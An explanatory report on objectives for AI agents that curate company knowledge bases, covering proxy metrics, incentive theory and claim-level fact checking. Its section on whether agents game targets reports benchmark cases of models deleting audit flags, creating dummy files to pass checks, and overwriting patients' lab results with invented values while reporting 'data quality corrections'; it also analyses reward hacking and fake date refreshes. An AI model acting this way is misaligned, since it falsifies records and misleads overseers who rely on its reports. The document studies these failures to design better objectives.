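# Objectives for AI agents that curate enterprise knowledge bases and document repositories

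## What does an AI agent do when it curates a company's documents?

A curation agent uses a language model, a program trained to read and write text, to propose or make changes to a company's documents. Companies use these agents to find out-of-date pages, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions, rewrite unclear text and retire pages that look unused. Much of this work used to go undone. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value.

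Telling the agent what to achieve is the hard part. An instruction to keep the documents good is too vague for the agent to check its work against. Easily counted measures, such as page views and recent edits, can improve while the documents get worse.

### What a knowledge base holds, and who reads it

A knowledge base is the collection of internal documents that staff and AI systems consult. Companies seldom keep it in one place. Oracle's *Content Intelligence* (2026), a vendor's guide to its own product, describes a typical arrangement in which customer service has its articles, human resources keeps policies in a separate repository, sales stores notes on competitors in another system, and procurement and finance manage contracts and compliance rules. One policy can exist in three systems in three versions. Oracle also counts chat transcripts, AI-written summaries and logs of earlier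 agent work as company knowledge.

Corrections don't reach all of these records. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 30 simulated company projects, starts from the premise that teams question and correct a result in later messages but leave the earlier record unchanged. A chart may still show the wrong number after an email has corrected it. Some knowledge is never written down. Keim and Kaplan (2026) point out in *From Scattered to Structured* that part of what a company knows about its own software exists only in developers' minds, where no curation agent can maintain it.

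Staff still read pages themselves, but many now ask an assistant instead. These assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, a search component called the retriever selects the passages that look most relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them. If the retriever picks an obsolete passage, the model may well repeat the outdated information in fluent prose.

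Other AI agents read the documents and act on them. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) gives the example of purchasing, where one agent handles purchase requests, another matches invoices and a third approves payments, all under overlapping procurement and finance rules. An error in a shared rule affects all three. Giving each agent its own copy of the rules doesn't solve the problem, because the copies become inconsistent over time.

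It is unclear how much of the reading is now done by agents. In *Nobody has been in charge for decades of the single most important...*, Han Wang (2026) reports that documentation sites on the platform of his company, Mintlify, received 257 million requests from AI agents in August 2026, against 131 million page loads by people. Wang admits that Mintlify stands to gain from his argument. Its sites may also differ from a company's internal files, and because a single question to an agent can set off several requests, the ratio is a poor measure of the number of readers. Wang's other point holds whatever the ratio. A person who notices something odd may ask a colleague, whereas an agent tends to take the text at face value and can repeat the mistake thousands of times.

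### The example firm

The example firm, an invented company, has 10,000 documents. Three of them call for different treatment.

- Staff read the expenses policy 4,000 times a year, and it exists in three versions.
- The VPN guide explains how to connect securely to the firm's network from outside the office. Its facts change about four times a year.
- The data-centre recovery procedure sets out how to restart the firm's computers after a major failure. Someone needs it about once in two years.

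Staff open the expenses policy about 8,000 times over those two years. A wrong meal allowance in it causes a few awkward reimbursements, while a missing step in the recovery procedure could keep the whole firm offline.

### One turn of the curation cycle

The software company Slite sells a curation agent and describes the agent's cycle in *How to keep your knowledge base in sync with your codebase (automatically)* (2026). Other designs follow much the same order: detect a change or defect, gather evidence, propose an edit, obtain approval or act, and record the result.

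Detection can start from an event, a schedule or readers' behaviour. Suppose the example firm's IT team replaces the VPN's login server and closes the work ticket. The closed ticket triggers the agent, which looks for documents that the change may have made wrong. An agent on a schedule would instead recheck the guide every week or month, and one that monitors readers' behaviour might respond to repeated failed searches for "VPN login".

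To gather evidence, the agent breaks the guide into claims. A claim is one factual statement that a reader can understand and check on its own, such as the address of the login server. Slite's *Self-maintaining documentation* describes an agent that compares each claim with information in the company's connected tools and leaves accurate text alone. The agent can only check claims against information it can access. Slite's standard connection to code-hosting services covers issues and summary data about code changes but not the full code, so an agent using it could learn that a setting had changed without seeing the new value.

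Evidence that a document needs updating can also mislead the agent. Keim and Kaplan, who plan an agent for software architecture documents but have not yet tested one, warn that it must separate real conflicts from its own misreadings and recognise planned mismatches, where a document describes a change that engineers have agreed on but not yet built. Slite advises against updating historical decision records, because they exist to preserve what was true at the time.

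The agent then drafts its edit. In Slite's product, the reviewer sees the old and new text side by side with a short reason for the change, and accepts or dismisses it.

Designs differ most over whether that reviewer is always necessary. Slite sends every change to a person, arguing that no test catches a faulty page the way tests catch a faulty program, so someone ends up trusting it. In *Absorbing Complexity* (2026), a design for AI agents in finance, a periodic maintenance pass looks for stale entries and possible merges, recalculates confidence in each entry, makes low-risk fixes itself and queues high-impact changes for people. Keim and Kaplan similarly want their agent to settle minor inconsistencies alone but ask the responsible people before removing information or merging conflicting decisions. Where a company draws the line between low and high risk determines how much text can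 change without anyone reading the change.

The last step is to record the edit. Slite's log shows whether an accepted edit came from a colleague, a software interface or the agent. A useful log would also include the evidence for the edit, because whoever is later responsible for the page has to judge whether the change was sound.

GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) reports on agents that maintain the company's own software documentation through pull requests, which are proposed changes that await acceptance. The project accepted 57 of 59 proposals from an agent that updates pages daily, 88 of 103 from one that trims wordy text, and 9 of 21 from one that reads the documentation as a newcomer would and looks for confusing steps. GitHub attributes the last agent's low acceptance rate to the exploratory nature of its work, since some of its proposals were too ambitious to carry out at once.

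GitHub reported these counts itself and describes the process as "human/agent review", so acceptance does not prove that a person read the proposal. A high acceptance rate may reflect good edits, safe edits or hurried reviewers. By acceptance rate alone, the newcomer agent looks like the worst of the three, but it may be finding problems that the others cannot detect.

### Which actions can someone undo?

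The table lists the actions a curation agent can take, from easiest to hardest to reverse, assuming that the system keeps earlier versions of each page.

| Action | What changes | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A warning or task appears; the text stays the same | Dismiss the flag |
| Change metadata | A label changes, such as the page's owner or status | Restore the old label |
| Archive | The page leaves normal search but still exists | Bring it back, once someone misses it |
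| Edit | The wording or the facts change | Restore the earlier version, which gets harder after colleagues have edited the new one |
| Merge | Several pages become one | Separate the pages, sort out later edits and repair the links |
| Delete | The page disappears, perhaps with its history | Recover a backup, if there is one |

An agent can retire an outdated rule by changing only its metadata. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) describes a rule that required Chinese names to match exactly in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. An expert later allows small variations if other details, such as the date of birth, match closely. The system finds the old rule by its similarity to the new one, detects the contradiction, and marks the old rule as superseded, with the date and the number of its replacement. It keeps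 the old text, so anyone who doubts the decision can inspect it.

Labeling a page as unmaintained can also hide it from search. Microsoft's *Improve your SharePoint site with Copilot in SharePoint* describes an assistant for SharePoint, the company's document platform, that suggests "demoting" pages that nobody has viewed or edited for a chosen period. A demoted page keeps its address and gains a banner warning that it is unmaintained, but it no longer appears in search or in AI agents' results. An editor can reinstate it by clearing one property.

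Restoring a page does not undo what readers did while it was wrong. If the agent puts a wrong server address into the VPN guide on Monday and the owner corrects it on Thursday, readers have already followed the wrong instructions for three days, and some may have copied the address elsewhere.

### Upkeep of human documents, or a wiki that the agent writes

Many curation agents work on documents that people wrote, so any mistake they make ends up in text that colleagues already treat as official. SharePoint's assistant, for example, reports inactive pages, broken links and searches that found nothing useful. Microsoft says that one of its product managers uses the tool every six months to find pages to retire or refresh, and that people make the final decision. Atlassian's *agentic pipelines to swarm documentation* describes an agent that starts when a file changes in certain code folders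 and proposes matching documentation updates, which a developer reviews. Atlassian says it maintains most of the internal documentation for Rovo Dev, its AI coding tool, this way.

The second design is the LLM (large language model) wiki, which Karpathy published in April 2026 as a sketch for others to build on. It has three layers. The raw sources are the original documents, which the agent may read but never alter. The wiki is a set of linked pages that the agent writes and owns. The schema is an instruction file that sets out the wiki's structure and the procedures for maintaining it.

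When a new source arrives, the agent reads it, writes a summary, revises the relevant wiki pages, perhaps 10 to 15, and adds a line to a log. To answer a question, the agent consults the wiki first, and it can save a good answer as a new page. From time to time, it checks the wiki for contradictions, outdated claims and pages without links. The agent combines information from its sources in advance and stores the result, whereas an ordinary RAG system assembles its answer afresh for every question.

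An agent that stores its results also stores any errors in them. A commenter on Karpathy's page asks what stops repeated rewriting from removing nuance or turning a model's invention into accepted fact. The unaltered sources help if something compares the wiki with them. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) includes such a comparison. For each source passage, the system selects the relevant pages, drafts an update, and checks the draft's structure and its content against the archived sources. It records errors in an "Error Book", which supplies rules for later drafts. Program code repairs structural errors before the update goes live, but content errors seem to wait for a periodic repair by a language model, so a page could contain a known mistake until then.

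A wiki can also become outdated between compilations. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes an earlier method that compiles a wiki, tests it with questions, finds missing facts, fixes the gaps in place and compiles again. That method assumes that the sources don't change. An analyst's wiki from Friday evening may be wrong by Monday if a chief executive leaves over the weekend. When hundreds of new documents arrive each day, the system also has to choose which ones are worth including.

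The wiki may also not scale to a company's documents. Karpathy found that a plain index file works for about 100 sources and some hundreds of pages, but that a larger wiki needs a proper search engine. The example firm has 10,000 documents. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) examined the code of several open-source versions and judged them "personal-grade prototypes", though it was also presenting a rival system. More recent tools are closer to company practice. LangChain says its *OpenWiki* writes mainly for AI agents, links important facts to specific versions of their sources and can open a pull request when the content changes, but it gives no test results. A wiki also costs money to run, because every page the model reads or rewrites uses paid computing, as Iusztin (2026) discusses in *Build an LLM Wiki from First Principles*.

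### A framework against "knowledge entropy"

*Mitigating Knowledge Entropy* reports results from a live company system. It uses the term "knowledge entropy" for a knowledge base's decline into outdated, overlapping and contradictory information when manual upkeep cannot keep pace. The framework uses several agents and separates user-facing search from internal article maintenance.

The framework has three main parts. The first re-orders search results when several similar articles match, so that the system works on the right one. The second decides in a series of steps whether to, for example, update an existing article or draft a new one; the framework calls this decision a verdict. The third is a reliability score for the AI's contributions, which changes with expert feedback and helps reviewers choose what to check first. Human review is required because an unsupervised system could replace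 neglected pages with ones that sound confident but are wrong.

The developers report that verdict accuracy rose from 65.7% to 88.2%, the time needed to write an article fell by 75%, and the estimated saving came to $430,000 a year. The accuracy gain removes about two thirds of the wrong verdicts, but roughly 1,180 out of 10,000 would still be wrong, which is a strong case for the compulsory review. A correct verdict also means only that the system chose the right action. The article it then writes may contain a false claim, which would not show up in the time or money saved. The reliability score has a weakness too, because if reviewers check high-scoring work less often, they also produce less of the feedback that could lower the score.

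### Goal, metric and instruction

Verdict accuracy, acceptance rates and hours saved are proxy metrics, which a company measures in place of its goal because the goal is harder to measure. For the VPN guide, the goal is that staff who follow it get connected, and a possible metric is the share of the guide's claims that match the current settings. The agent receives an instruction, such as "compare this guide with the IT team's records each week and propose corrections". If the company trains the model, it may also supply a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase.

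The metric can miss part of the goal. The guide can score 100% because every claim in it is correct, while a missing step leaves staff stuck. An agent can also follow its instruction and still score poorly if the IT team updates its records late. A company with thousands of edits to grade may use an LLM judge, a language model that grades documents, edits or answers. The judge's grade is another proxy, and an agent rewarded for high grades may learn to use phrasing that the judge grades highly.

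Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a poorer guide to what it stood for once people or machines work to raise it. This can happen to the acceptance rate even when reviewers make no mistakes. An agent told to get as many edits accepted as possible could spend all year correcting commas in the expenses policy while leaving three versions of the policy in place.

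## Why do page views, article counts and edit dates make poor objectives?

A company that wants a better target than accepted edits will probably look first at the numbers it already collects. GitLab's *Reporting and Metrics*, a page in the software company's handbook, lists what GitLab plans to measure for its support articles, including article views, searches, articles drafted and modified, readers' ratings, and ticket deflection (problems that customers solved without contacting support). These numbers help GitLab learn whether people find and use its articles, but they make worse targets for an agent because it can raise most of them without improving any document.

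### What the numbers record

A page view records that somebody opened a page, which suggests that people want information on the topic and that search results or links led them to the page. A click on a search result means that the title and preview looked promising. Views and clicks don't show whether the page answered the question or whether the answer was right.

Views can also fall because the documents got better. Suppose staff at the example firm have 2,500 questions about expenses each year, and for 1,500 of them they open a second version of the policy because the first looks doubtful, making 4,000 views in total. If the agent merges the three versions into one correct page, views drop to 2,500. If an assistant then answers 1,500 of the questions in a chat window, and the firm's software doesn't log those answers as views, the count falls to 1,000. Staff are better off, but an agent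 with page views as its objective has lost three quarters of its score.

An article count rises when someone fills a real gap, but it also rises when someone writes the fourth guide to the same printer, and it falls when someone merges duplicates. An edit date records when someone last saved a page, which is a poor measure of freshness, meaning how well a document matches current facts and rules. The data-centre recovery procedure may stay correct for two years without an edit. The VPN guide becomes wrong as soon as the IT team replaces the login server, even if someone edited it that morning.

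Some evidence suggests that tuning a language model to please an audience can make it less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to compete for simulated audiences. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so disinformation may have started from a low base. Staff looking up a meal allowance are also a very different audience from people scrolling through posts. The result is still a warning against rewarding an agent for clicks and relying on an instruction to keep its text accurate.

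### Ten articles a month

Companies have also set article targets for people. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 7.1* describes what happens when each employee must write ten articles a month. People write the ten articles, but often in the last few days of the month, and the articles contain little beyond phrases like "fixed customer problem". The Consortium, a membership body, maintains KCS, a method that began with support staff capturing and reusing what they learn as they solve customers' problems. KCS stood for Knowledge-Centered Service until April 2026, when it became Knowledge-Centered Success, according to the Consortium's *The Next Era of KCS*.

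Targets for reusing articles had similar effects. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 7.2* reports that some organisations measured staff by how often they linked an article to a customer's case. Staff met the goals, but the knowledge base filled with invalid and duplicate articles. Besides the staff time wasted, everyone who searches later has to sort through those articles.

The Consortium's rule is to set goals for outcomes and never for activities. An activity measure counts what someone did, such as articles written, while an outcome measure records what changed for the people or systems that use the articles. In doubtful cases, the Consortium's test is that a measure is probably an activity measure if it is easy to take and easy to manipulate, and probably an outcome measure if it is hard to take and hard to manipulate, or only available after the event.

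Page views fit awkwardly into this scheme because readers, not the agent, produce them. But they are easy to count and inflate, so under the test they are classed as activities and make a poor goal. The test works less well for an LLM judge's grade or a satisfaction survey, which can be hard to collect but still easy to influence.

Activity counts are still useful to monitor. As a knowledge base matures, the Consortium expects staff to create fewer new articles and reuse existing ones more, because most known answers are already written down. A permanent target for new articles works against that pattern. The Consortium also tracks the link rate, the share of suitable cases to which staff attach an article, and considers 60–80% generally healthy. It warns that these trends stop being informative once someone sets goals for them.

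No single number captures value, so the Consortium uses what it calls triangulation. It compares trends in activity, outcomes measured against goals, and checklist scores that rate a sample of articles against the organisation's content standard.

The Consortium's worked example concerns two employees, Hector and Kim, who both have high link rates. Most of Kim's links go to articles she has just written, however. She seldom reuses or improves other people's articles, and colleagues seldom use hers. Hector scores 98% on the content checklist, while Kim scores 75.3%, which is below the goal, and many of her articles are duplicates. The Consortium infers that she writes without searching first. It also allows that she may be supporting a new product with few existing articles to reuse, though the duplicates count against this explanation.

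The Consortium advises managers to discuss how Kim works and to avoid talk of "fixing her numbers", because she could do just that and make the numbers meaningless. This advice is harder to apply to an agent, because a manager can look at Kim's figures without making them her goal, but any number in an agent's instructions or training reward is already a goal. The nearest equivalent is to leave activity counts out of the instructions and reward, and show them only to the people who supervise the agent.

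This evidence comes from practitioners' experience, not a controlled study. The Consortium does not say how many companies its account covers or compare them with similar companies that set no targets, and it offers training and certification in its own method. Its account is plausible but does not show how much damage an article target usually does.

The checklist score also calls for some caution, because it is a proxy metric. The Consortium classes it as an outcome and sets a goal for it, but the checklist grades the article rather than what happened to the person who used it. An article can have every part that the content standard requires and still send readers to the wrong server, and a reviewer will miss the error unless they try the address. Sampling makes the score harder to inflate than a raw count, because authors don't know which articles a reviewer will pick. That protection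 is weaker against a language model, which can easily put all 10,000 documents in the approved format.

### Why a strong incentive can backfire

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic explanation. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and the paper's model shows the conditions under which this would happen.

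An employee divides effort between two activities, t₁ and t₂. The employer's benefit is B(t₁, t₂), and the effort costs the employee C(t₁, t₂). The employer can measure t₁, with some random error, and cannot measure t₂ at all. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each measured unit of t₁. The employee chooses the efforts that leave the best return after costs, and the employer sets α with that response in mind. If the employee puts some effort into both activities, the best bonus is

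α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more of each activity. The C terms with two subscripts describe how the cost of extra effort changes, and C₁₂ is positive when work on one activity makes work on the other more costly. The term r measures how much the employee dislikes risk, and σ² is the size of the measurement error.

The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the measure is noisy, but the numerator determines whether there should be a bonus at all. The numerator is the value gained from extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces, because C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work.

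Suppose an agent can either update pages, which the firm counts, or check facts, which it doesn't, and that an extra unit of updating is worth 1 to the firm and an extra unit of checking is worth 3. If each extra unit of updating displaces 0.2 units of checking, the numerator is 1 − (3 × 0.2) = 0.4, so a modest reward for updates makes sense. If it displaces a third of a unit, the numerator is zero, and so is the best reward. If it displaces half a unit, the numerator is −0.5, and the firm would do better to penalise updates.

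Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result, using the example of a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and work done without any care is worthless. The contractor can shift attention freely between speed and care, so any bonus for speed draws all of it to speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This assumes the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, since otherwise a fixed sum would buy nothing.

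That last assumption fits an AI agent well, because a language model told to check a guide will generally do so even if it isn't scored on it. The assumption of limited attention partly applies. The agent doesn't tire, but it has a computing budget, and its reviewers can read only so many proposals. A company can ease the trade-off by buying more computing, but the reviewers' time remains scarce.

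Risk matters less for an AI agent, because it has no income to protect, and the contractor result doesn't depend on risk anyway. Software can count edits exactly, so the measurement problem is manipulation rather than random error. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manipulation can replace random error in their model and lead to the same best incentives.

This argument assumes that the agent responds to the reward, which may not be true. Training the model on a metric pushes its behaviour towards that metric, but if the company only mentions the metric in the instructions, the response depends on the model.

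Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, express that uncertainty as a single number between 0 and 1, the "alignment gap" λ. Their agent splits a fixed budget among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. λ measures how much the evaluation, rather than the company's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If a quality is worth w to the company and earns a reward of r in the evaluation, the agent gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. An unmeasured quality gets only (1 − λ)w.

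Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, with w = 1, but the evaluation rewards only one of them, at r = 2. Suppose also that quality grows with the square root of effort, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The company wants an even split of effort. With λ at 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the agent puts 90% of its effort into the measured quality. With λ at 0.1, the split is about 60 to 40.

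Wang and Huang conclude that some neglect of unmeasured qualities is inevitable. They assume that λ is above zero, so their proof cannot show how large the problem is for a particular agent. They suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

The older model also suggests remedies. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong incentives only for the first. They also treat restrictions on what employees may do as a substitute for incentives. A company could apply both ideas by giving one agent a target for repairing broken links and letting it change nothing else, while another agent reviews content without a numerical target. The link agent's target would still need careful wording, because the agent could also lower the number of broken links by deleting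 them.

### Do AI agents game such targets?

No one appears to have documented a curation agent padding an article count or re-dating pages to reach a target, so the argument against these objectives rests on analogy with both people and AI agents in other kinds of work.

The nearest test, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), gave 12 language models 40 simulated work tasks, each with a performance target that conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. Rates of deliberate rule-breaking ranged from 0.0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models broke a rule in at least a quarter of their runs. Some agents deleted audit flags. Others created dummy files, much like the employees' near-empty articles, because the checking software tested only whether a file existed.

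In one task similar to curation, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file met the medical cut-off. The model MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as probable data entry errors, without evidence. It overwrote them with invented values and reported that it had applied "data quality corrections". A curation agent could do the same if it can edit the fields that determine its score, such as a review date or a "verified" label.

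Softer wording did not reliably reduce rule-breaking. Li and colleagues ran each task in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only stated the target. GPT-5.5 broke rules in 7 of 40 runs with the demand and 10 of 40 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

Li and colleagues say their benchmark cannot estimate how often violations occur in real use. They built the tasks to create pressure, deliberately left loopholes in some of them, and used language models to judge the outcomes. Nearly half the tasks concern healthcare, and none concerns a knowledge base.

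A numerical goal doesn't always lead to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated market in which AI agents run coffee businesses, agents that simply maximised net income never traded with or messaged their rival roaster. Net income is a broader measure than an edit count, since it falls when the agent wastes money.

Both tests check for rule-breaking, but the multitask model predicts neglect. An agent that spends all year correcting punctuation breaks no rule, so neither test would detect the problem.

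### Superficial edits

The commas belong to a family of cheap moves. Each one improves a number that a company might plausibly track.

| Cheap move | Number that improves | Effect on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Save the page with a new date | Average age, share of pages edited this year | None |
| Rephrase sentences | Edits made, words changed | None at best, a changed meaning at worst |
| Split one page into several | Article count, total views | Readers must open more pages |
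| Republish a page under a new address | Articles created, average age | Old links may break |
| Archive pages that nobody has edited lately | Share of stale pages | Useful pages may disappear from search |

Archiving is an especially effective way to make a repository look more current. Suppose 2,000 of the example firm's 10,000 documents have gone two years without an edit, and the firm calls these stale. If the agent archives 1,500 of them, the stale share falls from 20% to about 6% (500 of 8,500). The agent has not corrected any documents, and it may have archived the recovery procedure, since low use is a poor guide to what a company needs.

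A new date can also change what people find. Some search systems use a language model as a reranker, which reorders the first batch of results before the reader or the answering model sees them. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models react to dates alone. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two public test collections. They then added an invented publication date to the start of every passage and ran the ranking again. The lowest-ranked passage was dated 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top result.

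All seven models moved newer-looking passages up. The average date of the top ten shifted forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the collection. Each year corresponds to one place in the original order, so passages in the new top ten had originally ranked, on average, up to about five places lower than those in the old one. That average shift is moderate, but some passages moved much further, in one case by 95 places.

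Fang and colleagues also showed four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They added a 1980 date to the passage the model had chosen and a 2025 date to the other. The models switched their choice in 8.9% to 25.2% of pairs, on average. The researchers describe no control run with the same date on both passages, so some switches may come from the added text rather than the dates. Larger models mostly switched less often. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

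Preferring the newer of two equally relevant passages is often sensible, particularly for company rules, but not when the date is easy to change. If the agent fixes a comma in the oldest of the example firm's three expenses policies, that version will have the latest edit date. A reranker that uses the date may place it above the current policy, and an assistant may then quote the old meal allowance.

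Website owners have had the same temptation for years. Google (2019) told publishers "don't artificially freshen a story without adding significant information". It also told them not to delete a story and redirect readers to a very slightly changed copy. Google's John Mueller similarly recommends changing the date only after a page has changed significantly, Search Engine Journal reports. According to its current documentation, Google estimates a page's date from several factors because any single one can be unreliable. A company's internal search could likewise compare the text of successive versions instead of relying on the edit date alone.

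In *Websites Caught Lying About Their Last Updated Date* (2026), the search-optimisation vendor On-Page.ai tried to measure how common empty updates are. It collected 370 first-page Google results for 50 search phrases on one day in July 2026. Of these, 89 claimed an update within the past year and had a usable earlier copy in the Internet Archive. On-Page.ai compared the two versions of each page sentence by sentence and classed 41 (46%) as having changed only the date, 13 as cosmetic edits and 35 as genuine updates. One personal-finance guide listed five different update dates in about two months, all with the same time of day to the second.

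The 46% applies only to those 89 pages, not to all 370 or to company documents. In software documentation, the category closest to an internal knowledge base, only 1 of 7 pages had a new date and no other change. On-Page.ai also sells a tool for refreshing pages, so it benefits if readers worry about fake updates.

The true share could be higher or lower than 46%, although On-Page.ai describes that figure as a minimum. Its method ignored edits that changed only a date or a bare number, as well as changes in very short pieces of text such as table cells. It can therefore class a savings guide as unchanged after someone corrects an interest rate in a table, which pushes the figure up. Some other choices in the method push it down.

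On-Page.ai also found that Google's AI-written summaries cited 24 of the 41 pages where only the date had changed and 18 of the 35 pages with genuine updates. The difference is too small to show that a fake date helps, but there is no sign that a real update earned more citations.

### Counting changed claims

The interest-rate example shows why a company should count changed claims rather than changed words or sentences. To do this, software lists the factual claims in the old and new versions, matches them, and counts the additions, removals and alterations. The count is zero if the agent rewrites 400 words of the expenses policy without changing a rule, puts a new date on a page, or splits a page. If the agent changes the meal allowance from €40 to €45, the count is one.

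This removes the reward for most of the low-effort changes, but an agent can inflate the new count too. It can add true but useless claims, such as the year the firm adopted the policy, or split one rule into four smaller statements. Worst of all, replacing a correct claim with a false one counts as much as correcting a false one.

A better count therefore includes only claims that were wrong before the edit and right afterwards, and subtracts any that the edit made wrong. If the agent changes ten claims, and six are corrections, two are harmless changes and two are new errors, it scores four instead of ten. The company should also give no credit for repairing errors that the agent introduced, or a careless agent could earn points twice from the same sentence.

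This version still has problems. A corrected phone extension counts as much as a corrected step in the recovery procedure, unless the company weights claims by importance. An agent with a target for corrections also has little reason to check pages that are probably right, although confirming that the recovery procedure still works may be the most valuable thing it does all year. The count is also only as accurate as the evidence about which claims were wrong. The example firm needs that evidence for 10,000 documents, and it has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own opinion.

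## How can the accuracy of thousands of documents be checked?

A document is accurate if its claims are true. Software often checks something easier instead, either whether a cited source supports a claim or whether the claim agrees with the rest of the knowledge base.

A claim can match its source and agree with other documents but still be false. Suppose the VPN guide gives an old address for the login server and links to the email in which the IT team announced it. The page for new staff gives the same address because someone copied it from the guide. The email supports the address and the two pages agree, but the address is wrong because the IT team has since replaced the server. When a colleague first writes down the correct address, it may have no source and contradict five older pages.

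Agreement between pages is good evidence of accuracy only if their authors got the information independently. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which page is wrong.

### Checking one claim at a time

Many methods for checking long texts follow FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a text into short factual statements and calculates the share that a reliable source supports. In 2024, Song, Kim and Iyyer's VeriScore added a way to set aside opinions and other content that nobody could check. A curation agent can apply the same approach to a company's documents:

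1. Split the document into claims that make sense alone. "It uses port 443" becomes "The VPN login server uses port 443".
2. Drop what nobody can check, such as "The VPN is easy to use".
3. Find evidence outside the page and its copies.
4. Label each claim as supported, refuted or undecidable.
5. Route the result. The agent records the source and date for a supported claim, proposes a correction for a refuted one, and sends an undecidable one to the document owner.

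Splitting text into smaller claims costs more because each extra claim needs its own search and verifier call (*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, 2026). *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that models identified checkable content about equally well in whole sentences and in single facts, and used sentences to save money. Whole sentences may be enough for deciding what to check, but the agent needs single claims to decide what to correct, since one sentence can contain a correct address and a wrong port.

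The undecidable label needs particular care. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a filter for AI-written answers that separates unverifiable claims from false ones but counts neither as supported. If a chatbot drops both from an answer, the reader loses a sentence or two, but an agent that removed both from a company's documents would delete true statements whose evidence it had failed to find.

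An automated fact-checker can fail to reach a verdict even when it has the evidence it needs. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims with a small language model, first using a small collection of evidence in which the right passages were easy to find. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and for 33 of those the model had received all the relevant evidence. In 15 of these 33 cases, the model itself gave no verdict. In the other 18 it reached a verdict, but automatic rules meant to catch badly supported verdicts overturned it.

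When Pavlíček and colleagues searched the full source collections instead, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and more elaborate search strategies did not restore it. A long queue of undecidable claims may result from the search, the model's reading or the rules applied afterwards, so a company should read a sample of the claims before it pays for better search.

### How accurate are current verifiers?

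In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared several verifiers on AI-written answers that people had checked claim by claim. Their own verifier, also called EAVer, is a small model trained to group related claims and search only when its confidence is low. VeriFastScore is a faster successor to VeriScore that checks many claims together. The most important column in the table shows the share of unsupported claims that each verifier wrongly passed. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims.

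| Verifier | Unsupported claims passed | Macro-F1 | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42% | 72 | 0 |
| FActScore | 47% | 65 | 36 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 61 | 19 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 65 | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 74 | 3 |

Even the best of these verifiers passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. The results may not apply to company documents, because the verifiers with search used the public web, where evidence about a company's meal allowance or server address is unlikely to exist. The older methods ran on GPT-4.1, and a newer model might improve them.

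Speed is less of an obstacle. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore took about 104 seconds per text, while VeriFastScore took about 23 and reduced charges for outside services by 39%. If the example firm's documents took as long as those texts, checking all 10,000 one after another would take about 12 days with VeriScore and under three days with VeriFastScore. People would need much longer to review the flagged claims.

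### Comparing documents with a system of record

Checking is easier when the company has a system of record, the source it treats as authoritative for a fact. For example, the server address in the VPN guide should match the one in the network settings, and a page of office phone numbers should match the staff directory.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) separates exact claims from those that need interpretation. Each claim comes with a pointer to its source. Code compares an exact claim, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value. A separate model call checks an interpretive claim using only the claim and the cited passage, without the reasoning of the model that proposed it. The system rejects a claim if it can't retrieve the source, and it records both accepted and rejected claims. The example firm could use code to check the VPN server's port number and a separate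 model call to check a rule about which contractors may connect.

Software documentation offers some of the best evidence on how often documents and systems disagree, because researchers can compare the text with the code. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) used a tool to check the documentation of 1,991 functions (short units of program code) from 20 popular open-source projects. They examined the functions it flagged and confirmed that 211 of the descriptions, or 11% of the total, contradicted the code or described something the code didn't do. The true share is probably higher, because they didn't examine the functions that the tool hadn't flagged.

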